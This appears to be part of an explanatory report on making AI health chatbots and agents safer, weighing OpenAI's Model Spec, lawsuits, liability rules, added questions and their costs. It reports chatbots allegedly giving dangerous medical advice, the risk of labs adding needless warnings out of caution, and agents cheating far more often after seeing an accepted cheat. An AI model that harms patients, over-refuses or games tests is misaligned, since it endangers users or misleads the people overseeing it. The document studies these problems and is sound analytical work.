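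For now, the Spec is partly a statement of intentions. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect it and that the company is exploring new ways to train them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one and criticises many of its new examples for having answers that are too obvious. Such examples give little help when the values conflict. If a patient writes "no questions, just tell me what to take", respecting that choice means skipping the questions, which risks missing an emergency. A mandatory sequence of questions settles this conflict in advance, though perhaps too rigidly for some patients.

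### Lawsuits, friction and lessons for users

A lab's incentives don't always favour the changes that would help users most. Tanatarova reports that in July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in his lung nearly killed him. In October, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy filed a wrongful-death suit. She had died after reducing her medication, and the family alleges that ChatGPT gave her dangerous and inaccurate advice. Even unproven, such claims give OpenAI a financial reason to prevent its chatbot's worst advice.

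Lawsuits might also encourage excessive caution, since a lab could protect itself by adding warnings to every answer or telling every user to see a doctor. In the German experiment with ChatGPT and Ada, people who saw ChatGPT's advice became less likely to recognise when they could safely stay at home. Lawsuits could also discourage user trials, because bad results would be evidence that the lab knew about the problem.

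A draft bill in Utah would set out who can be held responsible when medical AI harms a patient, including developers, doctors and healthcare organisations. If the lab were responsible for the model and the hospital for its procedure for using it, each would have a reason to improve what it controls. They would still dispute who is responsible for errors that come from the combination, such as a missed question that the hospital expected the model to ask and the lab expected the hospital to require.

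Friction also has a commercial cost. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, responded to what he called "strong reactions" from users by explaining that the system switched models temporarily, message by message, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

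Users seem to object less to changes they don't notice. In OpenAI's internal tests, people showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with safety summaries and those written without them. This gives labs a reason to favour hidden changes over questions that delay an answer. But OpenAI's summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes, and a user may not know that a mistaken summary has made the chatbot more cautious.

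Judging by the ratings in Google's Wayfinding study, visible questions may not drive people away, at least if a provisional answer appears beside them.

#### Who should teach people to use a chatbot?

Teaching people to describe their symptoms more fully would not change the product. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) observes that Britain's National Health Service has no obvious mandate to teach the public to use commercial AI tools. But patients use these tools anyway, and Flashman asks whether the service should help them use the tools more safely. Labs can reach their users more easily than the service can, but they also profit when people use their products more.

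A doctor whom Tanatarova interviewed recommends asking a chatbot for several possible causes, the warning signs that call for a doctor, and its sources. This advice is sensible and requires only the user's time, but it doesn't help much with facts that people don't know are relevant. The same doctor gives the example of someone who asks which supplements help with tiredness. That person will probably get a list of vitamins and minerals and may never learn that the cause could be a thyroid problem or sleep apnoea.

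A chatbot that asks about other symptoms would help even people who have never been taught how to use one. Written guidance has also had mixed results in education. A lab could test its own guidance by showing it to a random half of new users, then compare their results with those of people using a version that asks the questions itself.

### The options and their costs

Few of these measures have a published price, so the table gives the main cost of each in whatever form is known.

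| What a lab could do | Why it might help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make its health chatbot ask about danger signs before it advises | SymptomAI's questions removed about half of the errors in lists of diagnoses | Slower answers, and some users may leave |
| Test major changes to health advice on people before release | Exams and simulated patients did not predict the Oxford results | About £2,900 in payments for a trial of that size, plus staff time and delay |
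| Train the model on conversations it handles badly | Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies after OpenAI's update | Computing and expert time; OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians |
| Limit what agents can reach and what they see of each other's work | Cheating rose from 33% to 94% after agents saw an accepted cheat | Less useful agents and less realistic tests |
| Have agents ask permission only before serious actions | People may read requests more carefully if they get fewer | Some harmful steps will go ahead without review |
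| Supply tested protocols with the model | Hospitals and schools would not have to start from nothing | Support for each customer, and new tests after each upgrade |

A lab that adds questions to its health chatbot should measure how many people leave before the end. It could run the same trial with both its old and new models. This would double the number of groups, but it would also show whether the upgrade had made the questions unnecessary.

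For agents, limits on access are the quickest protection, but they block more useful work as customers give agents more to do. Preventing an agent from sending email stops it from sending harmful ones, but also keeps it from doing most of an assistant's job. Training is expensive at first, but it then lets each customer give the agent more freedom at the same level of risk. A lab that sells agents for unsupervised work therefore has more reason to invest in the model than one whose customers check every answer.

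If labs supplied protocols, their customers would still bear much of the cost. Penda's coaching on ignored alerts, for example, took staff time at every clinic. A lab can write the alert and test its wording, but the clinic still has to pay someone to notice when people stop reading it.
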